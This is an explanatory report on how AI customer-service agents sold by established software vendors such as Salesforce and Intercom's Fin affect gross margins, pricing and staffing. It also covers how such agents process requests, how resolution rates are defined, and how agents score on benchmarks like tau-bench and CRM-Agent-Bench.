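# AI agents for customer-facing work sold by established software companies, and what they do to gross margins

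## What software vendors sell, and what gross margin measures

Software as a service (SaaS) is software that a vendor runs on servers and rents to other businesses over the internet, usually under a yearly contract. Much of it supports customer-facing work, which includes answering customers' requests, selling to them and sending them marketing. Salesforce, a San Francisco company that earns most of its money from such software, and HubSpot, a smaller competitor, now also sell AI agents, which do part of the work themselves. Companies like these, which sold subscription software to many businesses before AI agents existed, are SaaS incumbents, or established vendors.

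Agents add to a vendor's revenue, but each task they attempt costs money to run, while a task in ordinary software costs almost nothing. A vendor can therefore sell more and keep less of each dollar. In the three months to 31 July 2026, Salesforce took in $11.3 billion, 11% more than a year earlier (Salesforce, 2026). After the cost of delivering its products, it kept 77 cents of each dollar, down from 78. Its operating profit was flat at $2.33 billion, though agents are only part of the reason for the lower margin and flat profit.

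### Seats and records

A SaaS vendor sells to businesses, whose employees use the software. Under seat pricing, the usual contract, the business pays a fixed fee for each person allowed to use the software. At $100 a month per seat, a business with 200 service staff pays $240,000 a year, whether each of them answers ten requests a day or a hundred.

Seats were a reasonable measure of a company's work while people did all of it, because a company with more work hired more people. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agents are changing how businesses pay for software*, argues that headcount no longer shows how much work a company runs through its software once agents do some of it. Nordqvist's example is Atlassian, the maker of the project tracker Jira, which said in September 2026 that it would start billing for most of its new usage meters on 3 December. The meters cover AI credits, steps in automated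 workflows, and some customer requests that an agent settles without a human. Charging for each credit or step is called usage pricing, and charging for a request only when the agent has settled it is called outcome pricing.

Agents can also cause seat loss, a fall in the number of seats a customer pays for. If an agent takes over the work of 50 of the shop's 200 employees, the shop may give up 50 seats. The vendor would then lose $60,000 a year, which it would have to make up with revenue from the agent.

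The software the shop rents usually serves as its system of record, the place that holds the business's authoritative data on its customers, orders or requests. When two databases disagree about whether a customer has paid, staff go by the system of record. An agent that handles refunds has to read that data and often change it, so the vendor that already holds the records has an advantage over a newcomer, which must ask permission to access them.

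Customer-facing work divides into service, sales and marketing. Service staff answer requests and complaints. Salespeople look for possible buyers, or leads, judge which are worth pursuing, and close deals. Marketing staff run the campaigns that bring leads in. Software for all three is a large business for vendors. In the year to January 2026, Salesforce had revenue of $41.5 billion, including $9.8 billion from its service programs, $9.0 billion from its sales programs, and $5.4 billion from its programs for marketing and online shops.

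Agent use leans more towards service. According to the investment research firm Zacks, HubSpot's service agent accounted for 53% of the AI credits that customers used in the first quarter of 2026, and an agent that searches for sales leads came second.

### Assistants and agents

Assistants and AI agents both run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. An assistant helps an employee, for example by drafting a reply that the employee corrects and sends. An agent carries out the task itself in several steps, often reading and changing records in other software.

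When a customer writes that a parcel has not arrived, for example, the agent looks up the order in the system of record, checks the carrier's tracking data, compares the delay with the shop's refund rules, issues the refund and writes to the customer. If the rules do not cover the case, it passes the request to an employee. When Salesforce (2026) announced its purchase of Fin, a maker of service agents formerly called Intercom, it claimed that Fin's agent "resolves complex customer queries end-to-end" over chat, email, text message and phone. Vendors differ over what counts as resolved.

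Either product costs money each time the model runs. Nicolo (2026), in *Something Is Changing in the Unit Economics of Software*, separates inference, which is running a model to produce an answer, from training, which is the one-off work of building it. Model suppliers generally charge by the token, a word or part of one, so a long exchange costs more than a short one. An assistant may call the model once to summarise an email, while the agent handling the missing parcel may call it at every step. Each of the agent's calls usually includes the conversation so far and whatever the agent has looked up.

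The research firm Gartner forecasts that the inference cost of an agent's workflow will rise more than fivefold through 2028, because products are moving from assisting people to carrying out many steps (Davison, 2026, *AI inference costs set to soar*). The forecast covers whole workflows, which are growing longer, while the price of running a given model is falling. *The AI Bill You're Not Watching* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026), written for Salesforce, points out that companies track the token bill because it appears on an invoice, but agents also use up other company resources.

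### From revenue to operating profit

An income statement starts with revenue, which is what a company earned from customers in the period, and subtracts costs in stages. The first cost subtracted is cost of revenue, or cost of goods sold, which is what the company spent to deliver what it sold, such as hosting, inference and customer support. The result is gross profit, and gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue.

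Companies then subtract operating expenses (research and development, sales and marketing, and administration) from gross profit to get operating profit. Operating margin is operating profit as a share of revenue. A sample statement for small businesses from the US Securities and Exchange Commission follows the same order. Revenue of $835,000 minus $250,000 for the cost of goods leaves a gross profit of $585,000, a gross margin of 70%.

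Suppose a software vendor sells $100 million of seats in one year. The next year it sells the same seats plus $20 million of agents that cost $10 million to run.

| | Seats only | Seats and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 million | $120 million |
| Cost of revenue | $20 million | $30 million |
| **Gross profit** | $80 million | $90 million |
| **Gross margin** | 80% | 75% |
| Operating expenses | $60 million | $60 million |
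| **Operating profit** | $20 million | $30 million |
| **Operating margin** | 20% | 25% |

The vendor is $10 million better off even though its gross margin has fallen by five points, so a falling gross margin does not prove harm. This result depends on the table's assumptions that operating expenses stay the same and that the agents replace no seats. If developing and selling the agents costs another $10 million, operating profit returns to $20 million and the operating margin falls to about 17%. If the $20 million of agent revenue replaces $20 million of seat revenue, total revenue stays at $100 million, gross profit falls to $74 million, and the vendor is worse off than before it sold agents.

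In Salesforce's quarter to July 2026, a $703 million rise in operating expenses, more than half of it in sales and marketing, offset a $702 million rise in gross profit. For the next quarter, to October, Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) gives an operating margin of 22.8%, up from 21.3% a year before, on revenue that grew 13%.

Gross margin can also change for reasons unrelated to agents, such as acquisitions. A company that buys another writes off the acquired technology over several years, and part of this amortisation counts as cost of revenue. At Salesforce, that part grew from $150 million to $234 million between the two July quarters. Without it, gross margin would have fallen from 79.6% to 78.7%, so acquisitions account for about two-fifths of the actual fall. Salesforce names spending on hosting and generative AI among the main causes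 of the rest.

Companies report operating margin in two versions, one under standard accounting rules and an adjusted one that excludes some costs, including stock-based compensation. Salesforce's figures for the July quarter were 20.5% and 34.1%, respectively. HubSpot (2026) reported 4.8% and 20.3% for the three months to June. Comparing two vendors requires using the same version for both.

Net income, the profit after interest, tax and investment gains, is a poor guide here. Salesforce's net income rose by 87% in the July quarter, to $3.5 billion, largely because its stake in Anthropic, a developer of language models, had gone up in value.

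### Why software kept so much of each dollar

Nicolo puts the normal gross margin for subscription software at 75% to 85%, and SaaStr, a publication for software founders, puts it at 75% to 80%. Both say margins are this high because a vendor writes the program once and hosts it cheaply, and each additional customer adds almost nothing to its costs.

Accounting practice also raises gross margins, because engineers' salaries mostly count as research and development, which is subtracted after gross profit. A vendor may spend $50 million a year writing its program and still report a gross margin of 80%, since cost of revenue includes little beyond servers and support staff. A vendor can therefore have high gross margins and thin operating profits for years. In the first quarter of 2026, HubSpot had a gross profit of $735 million and an operating profit of $28 million.

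Salesforce sells both software and people's time, and reports them separately. Subscriptions and support had a gross margin of 83% in the July quarter of 2025 and 81% a year later. Professional services, mostly consultants who set the software up and train its users, brought in $525 million in the July quarter of 2026 and cost $628 million to provide. Software can serve more customers without a proportional rise in costs, while more consulting requires more people's time. An agent does work that people would otherwise do, and its costs are somewhere between those of software and labour.

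When a vendor pays for each use of its software but charges a flat fee, heavy users can cost it more than they pay. Suppose a seat costs the customer $100 a month, hosting costs the vendor $20, and each call to a model costs ten cents. A user who makes 100 calls a month adds $10 to the vendor's costs and leaves a gross profit of $70. A user who makes 2,000 calls adds $200, and the vendor loses $120. In older software, either user's activity would add almost nothing to the vendor's costs. Nicolo thinks AI companies are moving to usage pricing because of this difference between light and heavy users.

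Vendors can cut the cost by choosing a cheaper model, at some risk to the quality of the answers. Many send easy requests to small models and keep the expensive ones for hard cases, which reduces the trade-off between margin and quality but does not remove it.

Inference gets cheaper every year, but Nicolo argues that this won't solve the problem by itself, because a lower price per call leads companies to make more calls, through longer workflows and more agents running in the background. Gartner's forecast rests on much the same reasoning. Survey evidence only partly supports this. ICONIQ, an investment firm that surveys software companies building AI products, projected in January 2026 that gross margins on those products would average 52% in 2026, up from 41% in 2024. The July edition of its survey, quoted by the cost-management company CloudZero, projected 53% for 2026 and 59% for 2027.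 Margins would not be rising if growing use were cancelling all the savings. The projected 2026 margins are still more than 20 points below the bottom of Nicolo's range for ordinary software, and the figures for 2026 and 2027 are the companies' own expectations.

### Who sells, who competes and who supplies

Established vendors can sell agents to their existing customers, whose records they already have. Their agent sales are growing fast from a small base. Salesforce put the annual recurring revenue (ARR) of Agentforce, its line of agents, at more than $1.5 billion in July 2026, up over 240% in a year. ARR is the yearly value of running subscriptions and usage contracts, but companies set their own definitions. In the same quarter, Salesforce began to count two other AI products, Slackbot and Headless 360, under Agentforce. Even with these included, Agentforce's ARR is about 3% of the roughly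 $46 billion in revenue that Salesforce expects this fiscal year.

AI-native rivals are companies founded to sell AI products, usually with venture capital. They have no older subscription business, so seat loss does not hurt them. EconoTimes' *AI-First Software Firms Grow Faster, But Embedded AI Leads on Margins* (2026) summarises a benchmark by the investment bank KeyBanc, which found that AI-first software companies grew recurring revenue faster in 2025 but had lower margins and less recurring revenue per employee.

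Model suppliers such as Anthropic and OpenAI train large general-purpose models and charge for their use. Established vendors and AI-native rivals both buy from them and include the charges in their cost of revenue. These roles sometimes overlap. Fin, which has more than 30,000 customers, trains its own models for customer service, and Salesforce completed its purchase of the company in September (Salesforce, 2026). Salesforce also owns a stake in Anthropic.

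Established vendors face three questions. The first is whether they can build agents good enough to do the work or will have to buy them, as Salesforce did with Fin. The second is how lower margins affect their standing with investors, who came to regard gross margins of 75 to 85 percent as normal for software. The third is how they compare with venture-funded rivals, which have no per-seat revenue to lose and no profits from older products to rely on.

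## How an AI agent handles a customer's request, and how often it succeeds

Fin is the best-documented AI customer service agent. Its maker, called Intercom until 2026, has described each step between a customer's message and the reply, and has published several years of success rates.

### From message to reply

Suppose the customer with the missing parcel writes a long message that complains about the carrier, asks whether the coat comes in green, and includes a pasted order confirmation. According to Intercom's *The Fin AI Engine*, Fin first filters out requests it should not handle, such as attempts to extract confidential data. It also checks whether the shop has prepared a fixed answer or an automatic workflow for the topic. A small model identifies the language of the message.

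Another small model then cuts the message down to the issue, which is that an order has not arrived. Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, said in *The Customer Service Revolution*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution from about August 2025, that customers include a lot of irrelevant material and Intercom does not want to pass it all on to the search that comes next.

That search covers the shop's help articles, past conversations and other approved documents. Fin gives the language model the relevant passages along with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, so that the model answers from the shop's own rules rather than from its training data. The search matches by meaning and returns a few candidates, including near misses such as an article on parcels sent abroad or last year's refund policy. A reranker then scores each candidate against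 the customer's situation and ranks outdated ones lower. Fin's *How AI Agents Use NLP and RAG* cites a test on 3,000 real queries in which a reranker trained on customer service data beat a general-purpose one from the AI company Cohere, raising the share of relevant documents that reached the top ten by 13.1%.

A larger model, Apex 2.0, receives the issue, the selected passages and the shop's policies. It can write an answer, ask the customer a question (such as which of two open orders is missing) or conclude that the case needs a person. Before sending a draft, Fin checks that it answers the original question and that the shop's documents support it. If the draft fails either check, Fin tells the customer that it cannot answer and passes the conversation to an employee.

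Once the customer replies, one more small model classifies the reply as satisfied, dissatisfied or neither, and another chooses whether to continue, offer to transfer the customer to a person, or transfer them at once. Fin reports that this last choice is right more than 98% of the time. At that accuracy, the model would choose wrongly in up to 40,000 of the two million conversations Fin handled each week in early 2026.

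Fin uses nine models, most of them small. The summariser has 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The models that detect language, read feedback and route conversations only pick a label, and Intercom found that a small model reads feedback as accurately as a large one. Writing the answer takes a much larger model. Apex 1.0, the predecessor of the current answering model, has "hundreds of billions of parameters", a company spokesperson told VentureBeat.

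In 2025 Intercom still depended on frontier models, the strongest general-purpose ones, for the hardest part of answering and for any task that changed records in other software. It used Anthropic's Sonnet models for both. In March 2026 Apex 1.0 replaced Sonnet 4.0 as the answering model for nearly all English-language chats and emails, as chief executive Eoghan McCabe announced in Fin's *The age of vertical models is here*. Intercom made Apex 1.0 by taking a model that anyone could download and training it further on its own service conversations. McCabe added that Intercom remained a heavy customer of Anthropic for other parts of the system.

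### Why a refund is harder than an answer

Reid told the Cognitive Revolution that models can already answer questions from a given article roughly as well as a support employee. He thought GPT-4, which ran the first version of Fin, was good enough for a large part of customer service. Refunds are different because the agent has to work across several outside systems and apply a policy that the business may have written vaguely, and businesses want it to be right "100 times out of 100".

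Some of the difficulty arises because a request can take several steps, all of which must succeed. If the refund for the missing parcel takes six steps, from identifying the customer to recording the payment, and each step succeeds 98% of the time independently of the others, the whole refund succeeds only about 89% of the time. For the refund to succeed 99.4% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.9% of the time.

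Mistakes also do more damage when the agent takes actions than when it only answers questions. A customer can question a wrong answer, but a refund sent twice costs money and leaves a false record, and the conversation may look normal. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) describe an agent that ran a $15.50 checkout twice in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, a Salesforce test of agents. Its reply was correct and it used the right tools in the right order. The error showed only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155.

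To contain this, Fin uses procedures, which are steps that a business writes for a task such as a refund and that the agent must follow. Fin now runs procedures on its own model, Apex for Procedures. In the company's tests, the model produced 15% more confirmed resolutions and 37% fewer hallucinations (statements with no basis in the sources) than Claude Sonnet 5, the best frontier model Fin tried for this work. Sonnet is Anthropic's middle line of models, below its strongest.

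Buyers differ on how reliable an agent needs to be. Reid said some businesses know how often their own staff get refunds wrong and use that rate as the standard. Others, in regulated industries, expect a regulator to understand a human mistake but are less sure it would understand a machine's.

### How Fin's resolution rate rose

Intercom judges Fin by its resolution rate, the share of conversations that the agent settles without a human. Sources disagree on the starting rate. VentureBeat gives 23% at launch, and *How Intercom Built a $100M AI Product with $0.99 Pricing*, GTMnow's interview with Intercom's president, gives about 27%. Reid put it at about 35%. All three figures trace back to the company, though they may describe different months or groups of customers.

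Later figures are more consistent. The average across customers was 51% when Intercom launched Fin 2, about 65% in August 2025, and 67% across more than 7,000 teams in March 2026. Salesforce gave 76% when it closed its purchase in September. The total rise is therefore between 41 and 53 points.

Reid attributed only a couple of the 30 points that Fin had gained by August 2025 to improvements in the underlying models, including the move to Sonnet. He credited the rest to work on retrieval, reranking, prompts and the way Fin splits up documents. His group tried about three changes in each six-week cycle, one or two worked, and the average rose by about a point a month. Intercom tested each change by splitting live conversations between the old and new versions, and it had enough conversations to detect a difference of a tenth of a point. This testing makes Reid's breakdown better supported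 than most claims of this kind, although outsiders have not seen the data.

Intercom's own comparison of models in March 2026 fits Reid's account. Apex 1.0 resolved 73.1% of issues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 both resolved 71.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%. Choosing the best of these four models over the worst was worth 3.5 points, a small part of the rise since launch. (The 73.1% comes from a company benchmark, so it does not conflict with the 67% average for all customers at that date.)

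One large gaming customer went from 68% to 75% overnight when it switched to Apex, the biggest jump from a single change in Fin's history. The general average then rose nine points in the six months to September, more than a point a month. Changes in who uses Fin, and for what, could account for some of that rise. In March, when he was announcing a model of his own, McCabe wrote that a few years earlier he had expected AI products to differ in what their makers built around other companies' models, but that he no longer thought so.

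Fin reports that Apex 2.0 produces 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations than Apex 1.0, but it gives no overall resolution rate. Adding the 8.6% to 73.1% would be wrong because the 8.6% is a relative increase and covers only conversations in which the customer said the answer helped. If customers confirmed 30 resolutions per 100 conversations under Apex 1.0, they would confirm about 32.6 under Apex 2.0.

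The success rate also depends on the buyer's own work. Intercom uses Fin for its own customer support, where the rate rose from just over 25% to more than 81% in about three years, according to Intercom's *Transformation in action*. To get there, Intercom made its help centre manager a full-time "knowledge manager" who prepares articles for Fin, created a job designing the conversations, and required that Fin be able to settle half of the questions about any new feature on the day of its release. Few customers will go that far, but those with a narrow range of questions may not need to, since some of them had already reached rates in the high 80s and 90s by 2025.

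### What counts as a resolution

These rates all depend on the company's definition of success. Under Fin's billing rules, a resolution is confirmed if the customer writes that the answer helped, and assumed if the customer receives an answer and does not ask for more help.

| How the conversation goes | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| The customer writes "that helped" | Yes, confirmed |
| The customer writes nothing for 24 hours after an answer | Yes, assumed |
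| The customer is annoyed by the answer and leaves | Yes, assumed |
| An employee joins in, but the customer had an answer and asked for no more help | Yes |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies | No |
| The customer asks for a person | No |
| The customer comes back to the same conversation for more help | No, Fin deducts it |

Intercom's own staff misunderstood the rule in the fourth row. They told customers at an event that a conversation would not count if an employee replied after Fin, and withdrew this after a user, bosbeest, complained on the company's forum in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. The definition of a resolution also covers requests that aren't problems, such as when a shopper asks for running shoes under $100, browses Fin's suggestions and does not express dissatisfaction.

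A customer who stops writing may have found the answer useful, or may have given up and phoned. Fin's deduction catches people who return to the same conversation, but a post on the forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), points out that it misses anyone who sends a separate email or calls a few days later. The effect could be large. Suppose 760 of 1,000 conversations are counted as resolved, 300 because the customer confirmed it and 460 because the customer stopped writing. If one in five of the silent customers had given up, 92 resolutions would be false and the true resolution rate would be about 67% instead of 76%. Intercom knows how many resolutions were confirmed and how many were assumed, and a buyer comparing vendors should ask for both numbers.

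Other vendors define a resolution differently. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* sets a 72-hour wait for chats and also requires an AI system to have judged the agent's answer relevant. The longer wait probably changes little, because Fin already deducts cases in which the customer returns late. The relevance check may matter more, because it can reject a useless answer that the customer did not contest. Two vendors could therefore report different resolution rates for identical conversations.

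Most vendors judge whether their own agents succeeded, often using their own AI, and many charge by the result. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* calls this an inherent conflict of interest. It offers Fin's own quality score as a remedy, but Fin's AI produces that score too.

### Tests with simulated customers

Researchers avoid the problem of silence by simulating both the business and the customer. In tau-bench, the best-known test, one language model plays a customer with a set goal, and the agent must help the customer while following a written policy and changing records in a mock database. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent passes only if the database ends up in exactly the right state and its replies include the information the customer needed. The original tau-bench had 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

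Several 2025 models scored between 22% and 44% on the airline tasks in *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard at Princeton University. By October 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87% on the airline tasks and 81% on the shop tasks, according to *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026). Claude Fable 5 scored 91% and 85% on the paper's Japanese version of the test. The test's maintainers had corrected some tasks in the meantime, so better models don't account for all of the rise.

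Yano and colleagues also found that about a tenth of the airline and shop tasks were invalid. In some, the customer's instructions did not specify which of several payment cards to use, so the agent had to guess. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28% on the six faulty airline tasks and 95% on the 41 sound ones. Weak models scored too high because the software threw out any run that ended in an empty reply. Counting those runs as failures lowered the small model Qwen3.5-4B's airline score from 93% to 29%.

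The strongest models have nearly mastered the old tasks, in which the agent receives the policy and the tools at the start. But real support desks keep their rules in hundreds of documents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank with 698 such documents. A typical task requires about 19 documents and nine or ten actions, and the agent can discover some tools only by reading about them. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the bank to freeze a card, but the rules and the card's history require the agent to cancel it instead.

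In March 2026, the best model completed 25.5% of these tasks, and the best score for completing a task four times in a row was 13.4%. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the top score was 39.7%, so finding the rules was less of a problem than applying them. By the start of December, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which runs the same test independently, with 51.3%, about double the best score in March. Two other models were just behind.

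In *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a test by Salesforce's researchers, leading agents completed about 58% of tasks when the request came in a single message and about 35% when they had to hold a conversation. The Decoder reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro never asked for a crucial piece of information in nearly half of the 20 failed conversations that were reviewed.

CRM-Agent-Bench, the test that caught the double checkout, is Salesforce's newest, released in December 2026. Banerjee and colleagues ran 16 systems on 555 tasks in nine areas of business, and a system passed a task only if it met every condition. Overall scores ranged from 64% to 84%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest. Customer support was the hardest area by 21 points, with an average score of 56% and a top score of 68%.

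In 650 runs the agent's reply was acceptable but the work behind it was not. Agents avoided forbidden actions in 91% of the runs that tested for them, but completed the whole task in only 67% of those runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed an average of 86% of the tasks over three rounds but only 78% in all three, so some customers with the same request would get different results on different days.

Fin reports a 76% success rate with real customers, while the average system passes 56% of support tasks in laboratory tests. One reason for the gap is that the tests concentrate on difficult cases, and real support desks also receive many simple questions that one article can settle. Fin's nine models have also been tuned for this job for years, whereas the tests use general models in a standard set-up. The two figures also define success differently, because an agent fails a test if it leaves any record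 wrong, but Fin counts a customer's silence as a success. The laboratory scores are therefore more useful for judging how agents handle refunds and account changes, and Fin's rate better reflects the whole mix of requests.

Simulated customers also have faults. The full title of *Lost in Simulation* describes them as unreliable proxies for human users. Reid found something similar at Intercom, where changes that did well on stored conversations often did worse with live customers.

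### What happened in support departments

The strongest study of AI in customer support examined an assistant rather than an agent. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed more than 5,000 support workers at a software company's help desk as they gained access to an AI tool that suggested replies. With the tool, workers resolved about 15% more issues an hour on average. Tannenbaum (2026) notes in *Selling in the Wild*, a trial of sales agents, that novices gained the most. Because a person read every suggestion and could ignore it, the help-desk study gives little evidence of how an AI agent would perform alone.

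Most of the evidence on agents that replace work comes from companies promoting a product or their share price. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time employees, most of whom worked for outsourcing firms. Klarna kept the assistant, but in May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people again because too much attention to cost had lowered quality. McCabe, whose own company sells AI agents, told the Cognitive Revolution that he had never believed Klarna's original claim because he had not seen any other company do the same.

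Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, said in 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because agents handled so much of the work. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of those employees to other departments. The company was selling the same agents to other businesses at the time, and no outsider has measured how many of the jobs it would have cut without them.

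Demand on Intercom's own support desk more than tripled after 2022, and the company estimates that without Fin, its AI agent, it would have needed at least 100 more employees. Reid said most of Intercom's customers had support teams about 30% smaller than they wanted, so an agent made up the shortfall and few of them laid anyone off. However, companies often cancelled outsourced support as soon as Fin was running. McCabe added that part of an agent's volume is new work, because businesses use agents to offer help where they offered none before, such as to customers on free plans.

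Even without new work, a resolution rate overstates how much labour an agent saves, because the agent resolves the easy requests first. Say a shop receives 1,000 requests, and its agent resolves 700 that would have taken an employee five minutes each. Employees handle the other 300, which take 20 minutes each. The resolution rate is 70%, but the agent has saved only 37% of the working time. McCabe expects that at rates in the high 90s, people could still be doing 20% to 40% of the work. A vendor should therefore lose far fewer seats than its agent's resolution rate suggests, at least when the customer is a business that staffs its support desk according to the hours of work.

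### Sales and marketing

Sales agents are easier to test because a purchase is easier to verify than a settled complaint. Tannenbaum, whose company sells a sales agent named Javo, randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to see no agent, Javo or an agent running on GPT-5.2. The trial ran from May to September 2026. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). The comparison includes visitors who never opened the chat, so it isn't skewed by keen buyers being more likely to talk to agents.

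It is also a vendor's trial of its own product. The revenue figure subtracts refunds and cancellations up to 30 days after the end of September. Tannenbaum published in October, before that window closed, so later refunds could reduce the gain.

Tannenbaum's other results deserve less weight. Like Apex, Javo is a downloadable model trained further on its maker's own conversations, in this case 4.6 million. Among visitors who used the chat, Javo's sales rate was 21.6% higher than that of the GPT-5.2 agent, which had the same interface and tools, but OpenAI already had newer models than GPT-5.2 when the trial began. On 20 sites with staffed chat, 11.26% of visitors who chatted with Javo bought something, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with human staff. Visitors saw at the outset that Javo was an AI, and those who went on to talk to it may differ from those who chose to talk to a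 person, so the similar rates do not prove equal skill.

Telling customers that they are talking to a machine can sharply reduce sales. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues on loan renewals, in which undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient employees, but purchases fell by more than 79.7% when the company disclosed the bot before the conversation. Attitudes may have softened since, and Javo's gain came with disclosure. In a more recent experiment by Fang and colleagues on a large international shopping platform, a chatbot that answered questions before purchase raised sales by 16.3% compared with no service, with no increase in returns.

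All of these agents talk to shoppers or borrowers. Much of what Salesforce and HubSpot sell to sales departments instead finds and qualifies leads, and a sale may follow months later or not at all. Nearly all the evidence on how well agents do that work comes from test scores, which are not very reliable. CRM-Agent-Bench has only 18 sales tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on them, but one failure would have lowered its score by more than five points.

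Marketing has the least evidence. CRM-Agent-Bench has only 21 marketing tasks, too few to rank systems reliably. *Salesforce Koa* (2026) tests Salesforce's language model as five kinds of agent, including a sales development agent and a marketing agent with 97 tasks between them. Koa's largest gains over its base model were in field service, from 74% to 91%, and store management, from 76% to 86%. Even a perfect score on such tasks would show only that an agent had followed its instructions in the software. A trial like Tannenbaum's is needed to measure whether a campaign brings in customers who would not have bought anyway.

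## How established vendors have built, bought and opened up to agents

Intercom sold help-desk software by the seat long before language models could answer customers, and it later built Fin, so at least one established vendor has built an agent that does customer-service work. Salesforce is harder to judge because it launched its own agents in 2024, agreed to buy Fin in June 2026, and now lets ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot work with the records it holds.

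### Agentforce since 2024

Agentforce is a kit that businesses use to build their own agents on top of their Salesforce records. It sold quickly, though many early deals brought in no money. Salesforce (2025) counted more than 12,500 Agentforce deals by September 2025 and 18,500 three months later, of which customers were paying for about 9,500 (Salesforce, 2025). Alpha Spread, a site for investors, puts Agentforce's annual recurring revenue at $540 million at the end of October 2025. The average paid deal was therefore worth at most $57,000 a year, about the price of 47 seats at $100 a month.

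| Quarter ending | Agentforce ARR | Growth over a year | Includes Slackbot and Headless 360? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $540 million | 330% | No |
| April 2026 | $1.2 billion | 205% | No |
| July 2026 | over $1.5 billion | over 240% | Yes |

Slackbot is an assistant inside Slack, Salesforce's workplace chat program, and Headless 360 lets other programs use Salesforce without its screens. The growth rate rose in the same quarter that Salesforce began counting these products, so the new definition may explain some of the increase. Salesforce has since stopped reporting Agentforce's revenue.

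The ARR figure also covers older products. Growth of 330% to $540 million implies about $126 million a year earlier, in October 2024, when Agentforce had only just gone on sale. Most of that revenue probably came from AI features Salesforce was already selling.

Product names can mislead anyone reading the accounts. Since early 2026 Salesforce has reported its sales, service, marketing and online shop programs, together with Slack, under the heading "Agentforce Apps". That segment brought in $7.2 billion in the July quarter. Agentforce's total annual recurring revenue works out to only about $375 million a quarter, so roughly 95% of the segment's revenue comes from the older software under a new name.

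Agents matter to Salesforce's growth, however. Agentforce ARR rose by a little over $1 billion in the year, which is worth about $265 million a quarter. Salesforce reported that subscription revenue rose by $1.13 billion between the two July quarters, of which $440 million came from Informatica, a data company it had bought. Agentforce could account for up to two-fifths of the remaining $690 million. The rest of the subscription business grew by about 4%, with some help from exchange rates. That is slow for a software company, but customers are not yet replacing large numbers of seats with agents.

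### What the task counts measure

Salesforce also publishes the number of tasks its agents carry out, which it calls Agentic Work Units. It counted 3.2 billion in the July quarter, nearly double the quarter before. For the quarter to October, EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) gives 7.2 billion, against a restated 4 billion for an earlier period. If the earlier period is the July quarter, the new counting method alone raised that quarter's total by 25%.

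A task in this count can be a resolved customer case, an updated record or an automated workflow that the agent has started. A resolved case may save an employee ten minutes, while an updated record may save a few seconds of typing, or nothing if nobody used to update that record. Dividing Agentforce's quarterly revenue by its tasks gives about 12 cents per task, while Fin charges 99 cents per resolved conversation. The low figure suggests that most of the tasks are small steps, though it is a crude estimate because the task count includes Slack and some customers pay for capacity they have not used.

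Measuring how much work agents have replaced would require the number of requests they settled and the time employees would have spent on them. Seat numbers are an indirect measure, and so far they have not fallen. On its August 2026 earnings call, Salesforce said seats for sales, service and Slack had all grown over the year and customers were leaving at close to the lowest rate ever.

Seat numbers lag changes in demand, though. A customer that needs fewer service staff but has a three-year contract can't drop seats until it renews, and Salesforce said on the same call that its contracts were getting longer. About half of the $66.3 billion that customers have committed to pay is due more than a year from now. Benioff called the seats "durable" in December 2026, and they may be, but it would take another year or two of renewals to find out.

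Repeat purchases are better evidence that the agents are useful, because a business that has used up its credits and orders more has presumably found them worth the money. Half of the bookings for Agentforce and Salesforce's data product in the quarter to October 2025 came from existing customers buying more. *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says 'Apps Are Not Dying'* (Millward, 2026) reports that Miguel Milano, Salesforce's president and chief operating officer, again put the share at half in August 2026, this time for customers who wanted more usage and credits. These repeat sales also closed faster than the first ones. The share doesn't show how many customers tried an agent and gave up, as many of those behind the 9,000 or so unpaid deals of 2025 probably did.

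### How Intercom became Fin

Intercom started in 2011 and became known for the chat window in the corner of a company's website. Before Fin, its AI agent, it had Resolution Bot, which matched customers' questions to answers that the business had written in advance. Resolution Bot sometimes resolved half of the questions, but only for businesses that spent a long time programming it, and most did not find that worthwhile.

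Asplund interviewed the two founders for *Eoghan McCabe & Des Traynor, CEO and CSO of Intercom* in 2023, as Fin was going on sale. McCabe had returned as chief executive about eight months earlier, when growth had slowed. The idea for Fin came from the engineers. Intercom had employed a machine learning team for six years, and one weekend Traynor texted McCabe that the team had built a bot that was "actually amazing".

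They got there by trying each new model from OpenAI as it came out. A bot built on GPT-3 made things up, which Traynor thought especially dangerous in customer service, because the customer doesn't know the answer is wrong and the business may never learn that the conversation happened. GPT-3.5 was much better, but the team could still get it to talk about subjects it had no information on. With GPT-4, the bot could answer when it had an answer, say when it was unsure, and hand the customer to a person when it had no answer.

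Asplund pointed out that Intercom charged by the seat, and that a good agent would shrink its customers' service teams. Traynor had already explained why the company was going ahead anyway. An assistant makes employees faster but still leaves the business with every request to answer, whereas an agent can settle a request without taking any of an employee's time. Traynor thought the agent was a much bigger opportunity. It would also reduce seat revenue more than an assistant would, so Intercom was choosing to compete with itself. McCabe reasoned that if Intercom did not build the agent, someone else would sell one to its customers, and that staying out was a serious risk too.

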